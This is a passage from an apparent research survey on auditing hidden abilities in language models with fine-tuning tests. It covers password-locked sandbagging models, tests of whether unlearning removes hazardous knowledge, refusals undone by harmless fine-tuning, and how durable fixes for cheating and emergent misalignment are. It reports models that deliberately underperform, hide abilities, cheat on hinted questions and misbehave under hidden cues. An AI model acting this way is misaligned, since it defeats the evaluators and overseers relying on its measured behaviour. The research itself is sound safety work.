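In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) had earlier trained models to hide an ability. They fine-tuned a strong model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The model's answers with the password show that the ability is still there, so the experimenters can try to recover it without the password and measure how much of it they missed.

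Training on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. One worked example can't teach a model to program, so the ability must have survived. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a page of code.

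Recovery also spread beyond the training examples. Training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and training on one locked task could unlock another, even when the two had different passwords. But training on a subject that the experimenters had never locked did little. At least in these models, this counts against a test suggested by the definitions, which assumes that unrelated fine-tuning removes suppression but leaves rerouting in place.

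The speed of recovery depended on how Greenblatt and colleagues had installed the lock. In a toy task with 18-million-weight models, those trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that acquired it by fine-tuning. Both kinds of model still had the ability, so an auditor who judged by speed alone would have wrongly concluded that it had been removed more thoroughly from the models locked from the start.

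Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic later used such models in a blind test (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). One group prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another group tried to identify which ones did. The auditors classified one of the five correctly without training the models, and two when they trained them on up to sixteen demonstrations.

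Training was still the best method the auditors tried. Training on one correct demonstration restored full performance in every locked model, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had a hidden ability. Training on other tasks or training the model not to refuse didn't work. The auditors had a weaker model they knew was honest, but they didn't have a matched version of each suspect model without the hidden ability.

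Other researchers have added noise to the weights of locked models instead of training them. In all these experiments, the password guarantees that the ability is hidden rather than lost, but it doesn't show where the lock acts. The lock might work by suppression, where the model computes the good answer and then discards it, or by rerouting, where the computation turns towards the weak answer in an early layer.

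### Do built models resemble real ones?

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to show some behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training recipe matters. They gave each small model one of three harmless traits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military topics. They built 61 models with seven training methods and adjusted the training until models with the same trait showed it about equally often.

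The models behaved alike, but the trait was much easier to find in some models' internals than in others. A language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations identified the trait in 41.1 per cent of attempts on directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues made 96 more models by training a clean model of a different type on an existing model's answers, and the same tool succeeded in only 16.3 per cent of attempts on these. Mixing the trait into a model's original preference training, which is closer to how a trait might arise by accident, also tended to make it harder to find than adding it afterwards. The order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training doesn't explain these differences.

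These experiments test how well tools read activations in models with added traits. They don't test models with hidden facts, or how models respond to further training. Even so, they give reason for caution in generalising from Kaleem's anchors, which were all trained to hide facts by the same method. A probe that separates these anchors from the reference with an AUROC of 0.9 might do much worse on a model trained differently to hide the same facts. The difference between locks installed early and late suggests that relearning tests have the same problem.

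*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a model organism should keep its general abilities and give no obvious, unrealistic signals in its text or activations. The suppressed anchors partly fail the second requirement because they lower the log-probability of the assigned cities by 10 to 21 nats, even for people no model learned about. A subtler method of hiding might not leave this signal.

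Kaleem's models are also more than a hundred times smaller than the 70-billion-weight model that Taylor's team used, and each fact is one token long. An explanation of how to make a poison has many parts that a model could lose separately. Those parts are not independent of one another as the invented birthplaces are, so held-out recovery would be harder to interpret.

The largest gap in these experiments is the lack of a rerouted model to compare with the suppressed and never-taught ones. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, built something close to one by applying circuit-breaker training to password-locked models. The resulting models still answered correctly when given the password. Editing the activations at one layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs with ordinary locks, but no single-layer edit restored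 it in the rerouted models. The two kinds of hiding therefore respond differently to changes in activations. Tan and colleagues didn't change the weights when trying to restore the ability, so their experiment can't show whether the two kinds also respond differently to fine-tuning.

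## Fine-tuning tests of unlearning methods

Kaleem had built some models to hide facts, and so knew which ones did. Nobody knows for certain whether a published unlearning method only hides facts, so researchers usually test it by fine-tuning the unlearned model and checking whether the knowledge comes back. What a recovery proves depends on the fine-tuning data.

The simplest choice of fine-tuning data is the forgotten items themselves. If the unlearned model recovers them much sooner than a never-taught reference model learns them under the same training, ordinary learning can't fully explain the recovery.

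Researchers can instead train on some of the forgotten items and test the others. If the items are independent, the model can't have learned the held-out answers from the training data, so no reference is needed to rule that out. In the gate-and-content model, this design also distinguishes a blocked fact from a deleted one, whereas the two return equally fast under direct training. The held-out score can still rise for other reasons, such as the model getting better at multiple-choice questions in general.

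Training on unrelated text gives the model no clues, even indirect ones, about the forgotten topic. But unlearning often damages a model, and almost any further training may repair that damage, so the tester has to check whether unrelated abilities improve as well. A failure to recover is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, since unrelated training also did little to unlock Greenblatt's password-locked models.

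### Independent facts and held-out recovery

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, introduced the held-out design. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. After complete removal, the weights should give no hint of which year was true. With $\theta$ for the trained weights, $Y$ for the answer and $U$ for the unlearning process, the requirement is

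$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0 ,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about another.

Nobody can compute how much information remains in a large model after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They randomly split the facts to be unlearned into two sets, $T$ and $V$, unlearn both, then fine-tune the model on $T$ and test it on $V$. A high score on $V$ means that the information was still in the model, while a low score means only that this attack didn't recover it.

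The test depends on choosing facts that can't help a model guess one another. Deeb and Roger prepared four sets:

- Years of twentieth-century events. The model has to say, for example, whether Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1971, 1973, 1975 or 1978.
- Questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. They grouped its subjects into ten categories with little in common, then used four for retraining, one for testing and five as the material to keep.
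- Hazardous-knowledge questions from the WMDP benchmark. They dropped questions that test a skill and questions that resemble one another, which left 785 of 3,260.
- Random birth years for invented people, which they taught the model by fine-tuning.

In each test, Deeb and Roger retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on another 157. They mainly used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and the unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. They mainly considered versions that had lost at most 5 per cent of their accuracy on retained material. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, since a method that affects only one format hasn't removed the fact.

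Every method failed on the three sets of facts from pretraining. After retraining on $T$, the unlearned models reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy on $V$ that the original model reached after the same retraining. This ratio slightly overstates the attack's success, because guessing among four options gives 25 per cent. If the original scored 80 per cent, an unlearned model with a ratio of 88 per cent would score about 70, which is 83 per cent of the original's margin over guessing. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to push accuracy on retained material down to 25 per cent, retraining recovered most of the forgotten years.

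The invented birthdays gave a different result. Recovery was high after RMU, but below 35 per cent after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best accuracy was 31.2 per cent. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a never-taught model would have a ratio of about 25 to 31 per cent, so gradient difference came close to the standard for removal.

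A second experiment makes this result more convincing. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half, as in Kaleem's suppressed anchors. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining on $T$ brought held-out accuracy back to 83 per cent. The test therefore gives a high score when this kind of fact is known to be hidden, and a low one after ordinary gradient difference. The low score could still be wrong if ordinary unlearning had blocked each birthday separately.

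The birthday result also depended on clean data. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining recovered the information. When Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, the recovery after gradient difference and wrong-answer training mostly disappeared.

Kaleem's results on invented birth cities fit this pattern, with held-out facts recovering more clearly after RMU than after NPO. Facts that a model learned recently by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts it learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect this but tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. If they are right, benchmarks of invented facts such as *TOFU* make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for the hazardous knowledge an auditor cares about.

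### Recovery from harmless text

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning differs in practice from training a model to refuse. They compared RMU, NPO and a standard form of refusal training on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights. The original model answered 64 per cent of WMDP's biology questions correctly, and each intervention reduced this to between 28 and 30 per cent.

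Fine-tuning on ten harmless texts brought the score back to 62 per cent after RMU, 57 per cent after refusal training and 53 per cent after NPO, with almost no change in general knowledge. Ten texts can't teach a model the answers to more than a thousand specialised questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Fine-tuning on a thousand harmless texts restored the original score for all three methods.

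These results are further evidence against the idea that unrelated training undoes suppression but not rerouting, because RMU, the most likely case of rerouting, showed the most recovery. However, the harmless texts came from neighbouring areas of biology, so they may have triggered the rerouting.

An informal comparison in August 2026 used training data further from the topic, fine-tuning six unlearned versions of Llama 3 on school mathematics problems. This raised accuracy on the biology questions from 28 to 70 per cent for RMU, close to the original model's 73 per cent, and from 27 to 49 per cent for NPO. General knowledge fell slightly in both. In a version of RMU that had a clear internal signal for refusal, switching off that signal restored none of the knowledge, so ordinary refusal probably wasn't hiding it.

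The gradient-difference model shows how this test can mislead. After the mathematics training, its biology score rose from 26 to 54 per cent, but its general-knowledge score also rose, from 25 to 55. Unlearning had badly damaged the model as a whole and the mathematics training had repaired it, so the biology result is weak evidence of what unlearning did to biology in particular. A correct choice also doesn't always mean that the model understands the answer. When the experimenter restored RMU models' scores by editing their activations and then read the models' explanations, only 40 to 47 per cent of the newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them.

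*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports the same kind of repair after relearning. A version of Zephyr trained with gradient ascent regained 17 percentage points on the forgotten topic, while its general accuracy rose from 26 to 55 per cent. Three Llama 3.1 models that unlearning had badly damaged stayed that way and regained about one point at most. Damaged models can therefore show either high or low recovery. Among models that still worked, the methods that looked best before relearning tended to decline the most after it.

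### Better controls

More recent tests deal with some of these problems. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, reports recovery on held-out forgotten items alongside the change on a matched set of other items. If both sets improve equally, the tester has probably repaired the model rather than uncovered hidden knowledge.

Unequal starting accuracies also make results hard to compare. A model that rises from 30 to 60 per cent has gained more than one that rises from 45 to 60, though both end at the same accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) saves a version of each model after every pass of unlearning, runs Deeb and Roger's held-out test on each version, and then compares versions that had almost the same accuracy before fine-tuning.

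*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) summarises the whole recovery curve in one number. The experimenters trained each unlearned model on 40 of 400 forgotten questions for 64 steps, with identical settings, and tested it after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. Let $p_t$ be the average probability of the forgotten answers at test $t$, $p_0$ its value before relearning, and $p_{\text{FT}}$ its value in the model that originally knew them. The rescaled recovery is

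$$y_t=\frac{p_t-p_0}{p_{\text{FT}}-p_0},$$

which is 0 at the start and 1 when the model is back to its original level. The final score is the area under this curve, with equal weight for each interval between tests. Because the intervals get longer, the first four steps of training account for three sevenths of the score. This makes the measure sensitive to a sudden early return, but two curves with different shapes can have the same area.

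Adding a new loss term to one unlearning method reduced the area from an average of 0.33 to 0.23 across three training runs. That is a real improvement in resistance, but we can't tell from an area of 0.23 how close the method came to removing the knowledge, because the scale has the original model at one end but lacks a model that was never taught the knowledge at the other.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes a retrained reference model. It fine-tunes unlearned models on all the forgotten *TOFU* answers and plots how much of the correct wording returns. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know" recovered the wording rapidly. Models unlearned with the paper's own method took longer, but still recovered it sooner than the retrained model.

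*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) uses no real training data to test image classifiers that have unlearned one class, such as one kind of animal. The early layers of a classifier turn an image into a list of numbers, and the final layer assigns that list to a class. Dehghani and colleagues generate random lists and select those that the final layer assigns to a retained class with little confidence. They relabel these as the forgotten class and retrain only the final layer, adding confidently classified lists to preserve the other classes.

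Real images of the forgotten class then often get the right label again, although none appeared in the retraining. The early layers must already have been separating them from other images. But a network can also separate images of a class it has never seen. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a classifier that they retrained without the class. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some exceeded this reference. Without it, the test would have counted some ordinary generalisation as hidden knowledge. The test needs access to the weights, and the experiments cover only image classifiers.

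### Models that should have lost the knowledge

A fine-tuning test is useful only if it can also detect successful removal. Four lines of research have produced models in which removal should count as successful, or nearly so, and compared them with a model that was never taught the material or with ordinary unlearning.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and a second, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities in both languages, a process called distillation, until the difference was close to zero. They also distilled the oracle into a new model with random starting weights.

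All three models now gave nearly the same outputs, including on Korean text. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the other two, which learned at similar speeds. A parallel experiment with multiplication and division as the forgotten skills gave the same result. So models that agree almost perfectly in ordinary testing can still respond clearly differently to training, which is what makes an audit by perturbation possible.

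Distilling an unlearned model into a new network may turn suppression into something close to removal. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model, then trained a randomly initialized network to match its outputs. Because the copy learns only from those outputs, it has little chance to pick up knowledge that the unlearned model retains but does not express. The copies always relearned the material more slowly than the unlearned models they came from, and some relearned it almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on it.

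Starting again from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N .$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model the noise replaces. Relearning became slower as $\alpha$ increased. The strongest setting matched the never-taught model and used 60 to 80 per cent of the compute needed for retraining. Intermediate settings gave curves between the extremes, so the transition from suppression to removal is gradual in practice too.

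In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept hazardous biology out of the training data by removing documents that contained several terms from a list related to the topic. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of the filtered data, then fine-tuned them on scientific text about the topic for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with existing protections added after training.

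A companion test fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This had no effect on what the filtered models knew about hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breakers, the main example of rerouting. An auditor could therefore use harmless data alone to distinguish these rerouted models from models that never had the knowledge. No published test comes closer to separating two of the three mechanisms by perturbation, although the same fine-tuning might have removed an ordinary refusal just as quickly.

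Filtering requires a separate training run for every combination of topics a developer wants to remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative that takes less compute, called selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, where biology made up about 137 million tokens. They reserved a small set of weights in each layer for biology and allowed text labelled as biology to change only those weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

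They then fine-tuned several models on a mixture of biology and other text and recorded how long each took to predict biology articles as well as a model trained on everything.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtered, biology articles only | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtered, biology and neighbouring subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

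The RMU model needed about a tenth as much biology text as the original training set contained, and the others needed about two thirds. To test whether masking had slowed relearning by making the model worse in general, Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general ability. The later part of the masked model's curve matched that of the model with only biology articles filtered out, so general weakness may explain some of the masked model's early resistance but not the overall result.

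*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends the idea to several topics at once. Its method, GRAM, gives each topic its own small module in every layer. Text on a topic always trains that topic's module but only sometimes trains the shared weights. Deleting the module should then remove most of the model's knowledge of that topic.

A model's knowledge of a topic is measured by how far through its training an unfiltered model was when it predicted the topic equally well. A score of 0.8 means the model does as well as the unfiltered one did after 80 per cent of its training. In a small experiment with children's stories, certain kinds of story were removed, and each model was then fine-tuned on a small sample of them. MaxEnt, the ordinary unlearning method in the comparison, trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens.

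| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM, module deleted | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's scores are almost the same as those of a model that never saw the stories, while the MaxEnt model has regained nearly all its knowledge of them. The pattern was similar in a model with 800 million weights and real scientific text. Across models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, resistance increased with size for both GRAM and filtering. Part of that trend comes from the test, because the fine-tuning sample stayed the same size while the original training data grew.

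These methods are still experimental. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that none of its production models uses GRAM, and that the researchers measured how well models predict text, not how well they perform real tasks. Selective masking and GRAM also require the developer to decide before training what it may want to remove, so neither can help with a model that is already trained.

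### Could related knowledge explain fast relearning?

Unlearning may remove all of a model's knowledge about one dangerous virus but leave much of its general knowledge about viruses. The model could then relearn the missing facts quickly using that general knowledge. If so, fast relearning would be poor evidence that unlearning had only suppressed the facts.

The results on children's stories justify this worry. A model that had never seen the forgotten kinds of story still scored 0.78, because most of what helps a model predict one story also helps it predict others. An auditor who expected a score near zero after removal would wrongly conclude that filtering had failed.

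A matched reference mostly solves this problem, because it has the same related knowledge as the unlearned model. Results from Shilov and colleagues also show roughly how much such knowledge matters. Their filtered model trained on text about medicine, chemistry and the environment relearned biology in 325 steps, while the one trained without that text took 350, a difference of 7 per cent. The RMU model took 50. Knowledge of those neighbouring subjects can therefore explain only a small part of the gap between RMU and filtering, at least in a small model trained on Wikipedia.

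Held-out tests avoid the objection if the facts are independent, as invented birthdays are, but real facts rarely are. A good general knowledge of history might help a model choose among four possible years once retraining has led it to attempt an answer. Deeb and Roger couldn't measure this effect for their three sets of pretraining facts because they had no model that had never been taught them. The effect would have to be very large to account for a recovery of 88 per cent.

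Models can also score well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, whereas random guessing would score 25. They also fine-tuned filtered models on documents full of false biology, and the models' scores often went up. The documents can't have taught correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the models became better at exploiting the questions. To reduce this problem, they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

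The objection is strongest when the target is a skill and no reference exists, as is usual with commercial models. Suppose a model has unlearned Korean but relearns it faster than an English-only model would. It may have kept Korean vocabulary, or only some general machinery for handling a second language. The definition of removal used here counts both as failures, because either one speeds up relearning. That definition is appropriate for judging how easily the skill could come back, but not for judging whether a particular sentence is still in the weights, which can be tested only with independent held-out facts.

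### What the recovery curves depend on

Studies of relearning differ in whether they publish a whole trajectory or only an endpoint, and in how they choose the training settings.

| Study | What it reports | Training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | Endpoint | Best result from six learning rates and six passes through the data |
| Łucki and colleagues | An endpoint for each amount of data | Several kinds and amounts of text |
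| *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* | Trajectory over 64 steps | Identical for every model |
| Dehghani and colleagues | Endpoint | Final layer only, synthetic data |
| Lee and colleagues | Trajectory over 500 steps | Several learning rates, best result at each step |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Trajectory over 10,000 steps | Average of two full and two low-rank runs |
| Shilov and colleagues | Trajectory until full recovery | Equal parts biology and other text |
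| Roland and colleagues | Endpoint | Best result on a small fixed sample |

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, so changing it can stretch or compress a curve without changing what the model holds. Lee and colleagues found the same ordering of their three models at every learning rate they tried, which makes their conclusion much better supported than a single curve would. Their headline curves show the highest score from any run at each step, which is a sensible way to measure the worst case. But no single model followed such a curve, so a plateau or sudden jump may appear only because the highest score switched from one run to another.

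Choosing the best of many runs also raises the score of a model that was never taught the tested information. Deeb and Roger's never-taught model scored 31.2 per cent instead of 25, and some of the difference may have come from selecting the highest score. The reference model therefore has to go through the same search as the model under test. A wide search is still worthwhile, because one badly chosen learning rate can make hidden knowledge look absent, especially if the developer has trained the model to resist fine-tuning.

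The stopping point can also change the ranking. For the first 150 steps, the model with selective gradient masking was more resistant than the more strictly filtered model, trained without biology articles, but both recovered fully at step 350. An auditor who stopped at step 100 would have ranked the masked model as more resistant, and one who measured only the time to full recovery would have found no difference.

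These comparisons all rely on how fast or how far a model recovers, not on the shape of its recovery curve. In the gate-and-content model, that shape gave a clue to where the damage was. Deeb and Roger already test held-out facts after each of six passes through the data. Publishing all six scores for the hidden birthdays and the apparently removed ones would take little extra work and allow a first test of whether the shapes differ.

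## Fine-tuning tests of refusal training and misalignment fixes

Held-out recovery works as a test for invented birthdays because learning one birthday doesn't help a model guess another, but behaviours aren't independent in this way. A model fine-tuned only to write insecure code without warning the user may start praising Nazis or suggesting expired medicine to someone who says they are bored. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it appears in models that never behaved that way before. So when a model trained on one kind of bad behaviour shows another, an auditor can't conclude that the second kind was already hidden in the model.

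A never-taught reference model is also hard to define for a behaviour, because pretraining text is full of lies, threats and bad advice, and any ordinary language model can produce them. An auditor can compare a corrected model with the same model before it learned to misbehave, but the earlier model may misbehave too. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught the open model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint. Before this training, the model switched to the hinted wrong answer on 26 per cent of the questions it otherwise got right. A fix that only undid the training would return the model to that 26 per cent rate.

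### Breaking refusals and restoring them

Guo and colleagues gave two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, extra refusal training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. All four resulting models refused every harmful request in a standard test. They then fine-tuned all of each model's weights on 100 harmless instructions with helpful answers, after which the models gave unsafe answers to 60 to 86 per cent of the harmful requests.

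A hundred harmless examples can't teach a model how to make a weapon, so refusal training can't have removed whatever information the models had about it. It's less clear how much they had, because an automated judge scored whether the answers were unsafe, not whether the instructions would work.

The size of the collapse depended on the training method. With low-rank adapters, the same 100 examples raised the unsafe rate to 11 and 25 per cent in the Llama models, and to less than 3 per cent in the Qwen models. An auditor whose provider offers only adapter training could easily conclude that Qwen's refusals were robust. The choice of examples mattered less. Picking the 100 that conflicted least with the refusals usually made the collapse smaller, but the unsafe rate still passed 50 per cent every time.

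These results give little information about the shape of the curve, because most of the collapse had already happened at the smallest dose, 100 examples. After 5,000 examples the rate was between 58 and 75 per cent, no higher overall than after 100. The larger dose also badly damaged the Llama models, whose MMLU scores fell from about 65 per cent to about 29, little better than guessing.

Guo and colleagues then trained the broken models on a few harmful requests paired with refusals. Ten such examples brought the unsafe rate back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. Because the safety examples train refusal directly, while the harmless ones weaken it as a side effect, these results don't show that refusals are ten times easier to restore than to break.

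Breaking the refusals with harmless training shows that the harmful ability survived refusal training. Restoring them tests what the harmless training did to the refusals. That training might have erased them, in which case the model would have to learn to refuse from scratch, or it might have left most of the mechanism in place and only shifted the model towards answering. Refusals would collapse in the same way in both cases, so the first curve alone can't distinguish them.

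To tell whether the ten examples revived a surviving trace of refusal training or taught refusal anew, an auditor would need to know how many examples a model with no refusal training needs before it refuses everything harmful. Guo and colleagues don't report this number, which could be small because one short reply suits every harmful request. They also don't report whether the restored models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, as a model taught by ten examples might well do. Huang and colleagues found that models relearn a behaviour faster the longer they had trained on it before, which makes a surviving trace plausible, but ten examples don't prove it.

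A test that changes no weights gives better evidence. Guo and colleagues made the broken Llama models begin every answer with an apology such as "I'm sorry". The unsafe rate fell from 86 to 35 per cent in the model with 256 examples of extra refusal training, and from 60 to 2 per cent in the one with 10,000. The apology alone could explain some of this, because in ordinary text a refusal often follows "I'm sorry". But the same apology removed about 60 per cent of the unsafe answers in the first model and 96 per cent in the second, which suggests that more of the longer refusal training had survived the break.

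Guo and colleagues take these results as support for their routing account, which places the switch between refusing and answering in the last layers. But breaking and restoring refusal can't confirm where the switch is, because a switch in the early layers could collapse just as fast and return just as easily. They locate it partly by copying activations from the intact model into the broken one. Copying the activation after the final layer restored 96.9 per cent of the preference for refusing at the first word. However, the model computes its first word directly from that activation, so the copy would restore nearly all of the preference wherever the damage was. Their measurements of how sensitive each layer's weights are to change support a switch in the last layers more directly.

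### Do fixes for misbehaviour last?

He and colleagues trained misbehaviour into models and then studied it. Their narrow-trigger case is the cheating model, which misbehaves only when the prompt contains a hint. For the broad-trigger case, they fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until it gave misaligned answers to 29.5 per cent of open-ended questions without any particular cue.

Besides gradient ascent, they used these methods to correct the models:

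- Supervised fine-tuning trains on examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely. They used a common version called GRPO.
- PEARL, their own method, is reinforcement learning in which the model must also recover from the opening of a bad answer.

The table gives the cheating rate of GPT-OSS-20B after each correction and after later training. It was 70.3 per cent before the correction.

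| Correction | Immediately | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 reasoning examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO gave almost the same results here, so an auditor couldn't tell from these figures which one a developer had used. PEARL was more durable on this model, but on the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL after 2,000 cheating examples.

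The cheating rate needs a second measure beside it because it counts only answers that switch to the hinted option, so a model that breaks down whenever it sees a hint gets a good score. Gradient ascent cut Qwen3-4B's rate to 0.6 per cent, the best result by this measure, but the model answered only 0.7 per cent of the hinted questions correctly. On GPT-OSS-20B, gradient ascent left the rate at 44.7 per cent.

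After training on reasoning examples unrelated to cheating, every corrected version of GPT-OSS-20B still cheated less than the original model's 26 per cent. In the broad-trigger case, the same kind of training didn't bring misalignment back, and the misaligned share left after supervised correction fell from 3.6 to 0.9 per cent. Refusals, by contrast, collapsed after 100 harmless examples. Harmless data can therefore work directly against one intervention and hardly affect another. This is probably because ordinary instruction data trains a model to answer whatever it's asked, which refusal training forbids, whereas reasoning data doesn't reward cheating or malice.

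### Comparing corrected models with a model that never misbehaved

Training a corrected model on insecure code again could revive its old misalignment or create new misalignment. He and colleagues ran the comparison needed to tell these apart, though they don't present it that way. They retrained the corrected models on insecure code, trained the original GPT-OSS-20B on the same code, and measured all of them at the same points. The original model had not been fine-tuned on insecure code before, so it serves as a reference for new misalignment.

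Four models also graded the answers. GPT-4o-mini's grades come from an earlier version of the study, *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, and the rest come from the current version. The table gives the share of misaligned answers for the original model and the model corrected by supervised fine-tuning.

| Judge | Original, 500 examples | Corrected, 500 examples | Original, 18,000 examples | Corrected, 18,000 examples |
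|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 9.6% | 29.5% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 5.6% | 13.9% | 31.5% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0% | 15.1% | 30.3% | 13.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 48.0% | 19.8% | 29.1% | 13.3% |

If the correction had only hidden the misalignment, the corrected model should relapse faster than the original model first became misaligned. After 500 examples, grades from two judges showed this and grades from two others showed the opposite. The result therefore depends on the judge early in the curve, where any surviving trace of the misalignment should be clearest.

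The judges agree that, after 18,000 examples, the corrected model was only about half as misaligned as the original model after the same training. PEARL produced stronger resistance, with misalignment below 2 per cent at every dose. Such resistance is useful to a developer but, as in *DETER*, it doesn't show that the old misalignment was removed, because the new resistance could be masking any trace that remains.

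The earlier version of the study also tested whether correcting one bad habit reduces another. The model cheated on hinted questions and wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Supervised fine-tuning against cheating cut the cheating rate from 90 to 0.8 per cent but left the rate of exploitable code at 86 per cent. GRPO against cheating cut the cheating rate to 2.4 per cent and the rate of exploitable code from 100 to 41.5 per cent, slightly below the original model's 45.5.

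A correction that affects only the behaviour it targets probably acts on that behaviour's particular cue, while one that also affects other behaviours must change something they share. An auditor who knows of two unwanted behaviours could use this as a clue without any fine-tuning. This clue is unreliable, because reinforcement learning against cheating left the rate of bad code at nearly 90 per cent when He and colleagues trained adapters instead of all the weights.

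### Changing the context and leaving the weights alone

A corrected model can also regain its old behaviour when only the prompt changes. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the answers to standard test questions were misaligned. They then added a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to make the model write its answer inside a Python template. This raised the figure to 25 per cent, although the questions still had nothing to do with programming. With only 20 per cent insecure code, 22 per cent of the answers were misaligned under the same system prompt. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under that prompt.

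The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were poisonous recipes for fish dishes, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers to 8.7 per cent of messages from a user bored on a fishing trip, and to none of those from a user bored on a road trip.

This is the test proposed for rerouting under the gate-and-content model, where a question in Welsh avoided a diversion that applied only to English. The behaviour returns at once, with no training in between that could have taught it. An auditor needs only the most basic access a developer offers, but finding the right prompt is difficult. Few auditors would think of fishing trips unless they knew about the recipes, so a model may pass the default test only because the prompts did not include its cue.

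A model trained on a mixture of good and bad data may have linked its misalignment to code from the start, so mixing in good data isn't quite rerouting. A closer case is a model that first becomes misaligned and is then corrected. Dubiński and colleagues tried this by training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The effect was much weaker. With the coding prompt, 0.41 per cent of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it, or roughly ten misaligned answers against one out of 2,400 in each condition.

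Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on the tests used to score them in training. Safety training on chat-style prompts eliminated the resulting misalignment in chat-style tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained when the models worked as agents.

### Inoculation prompting

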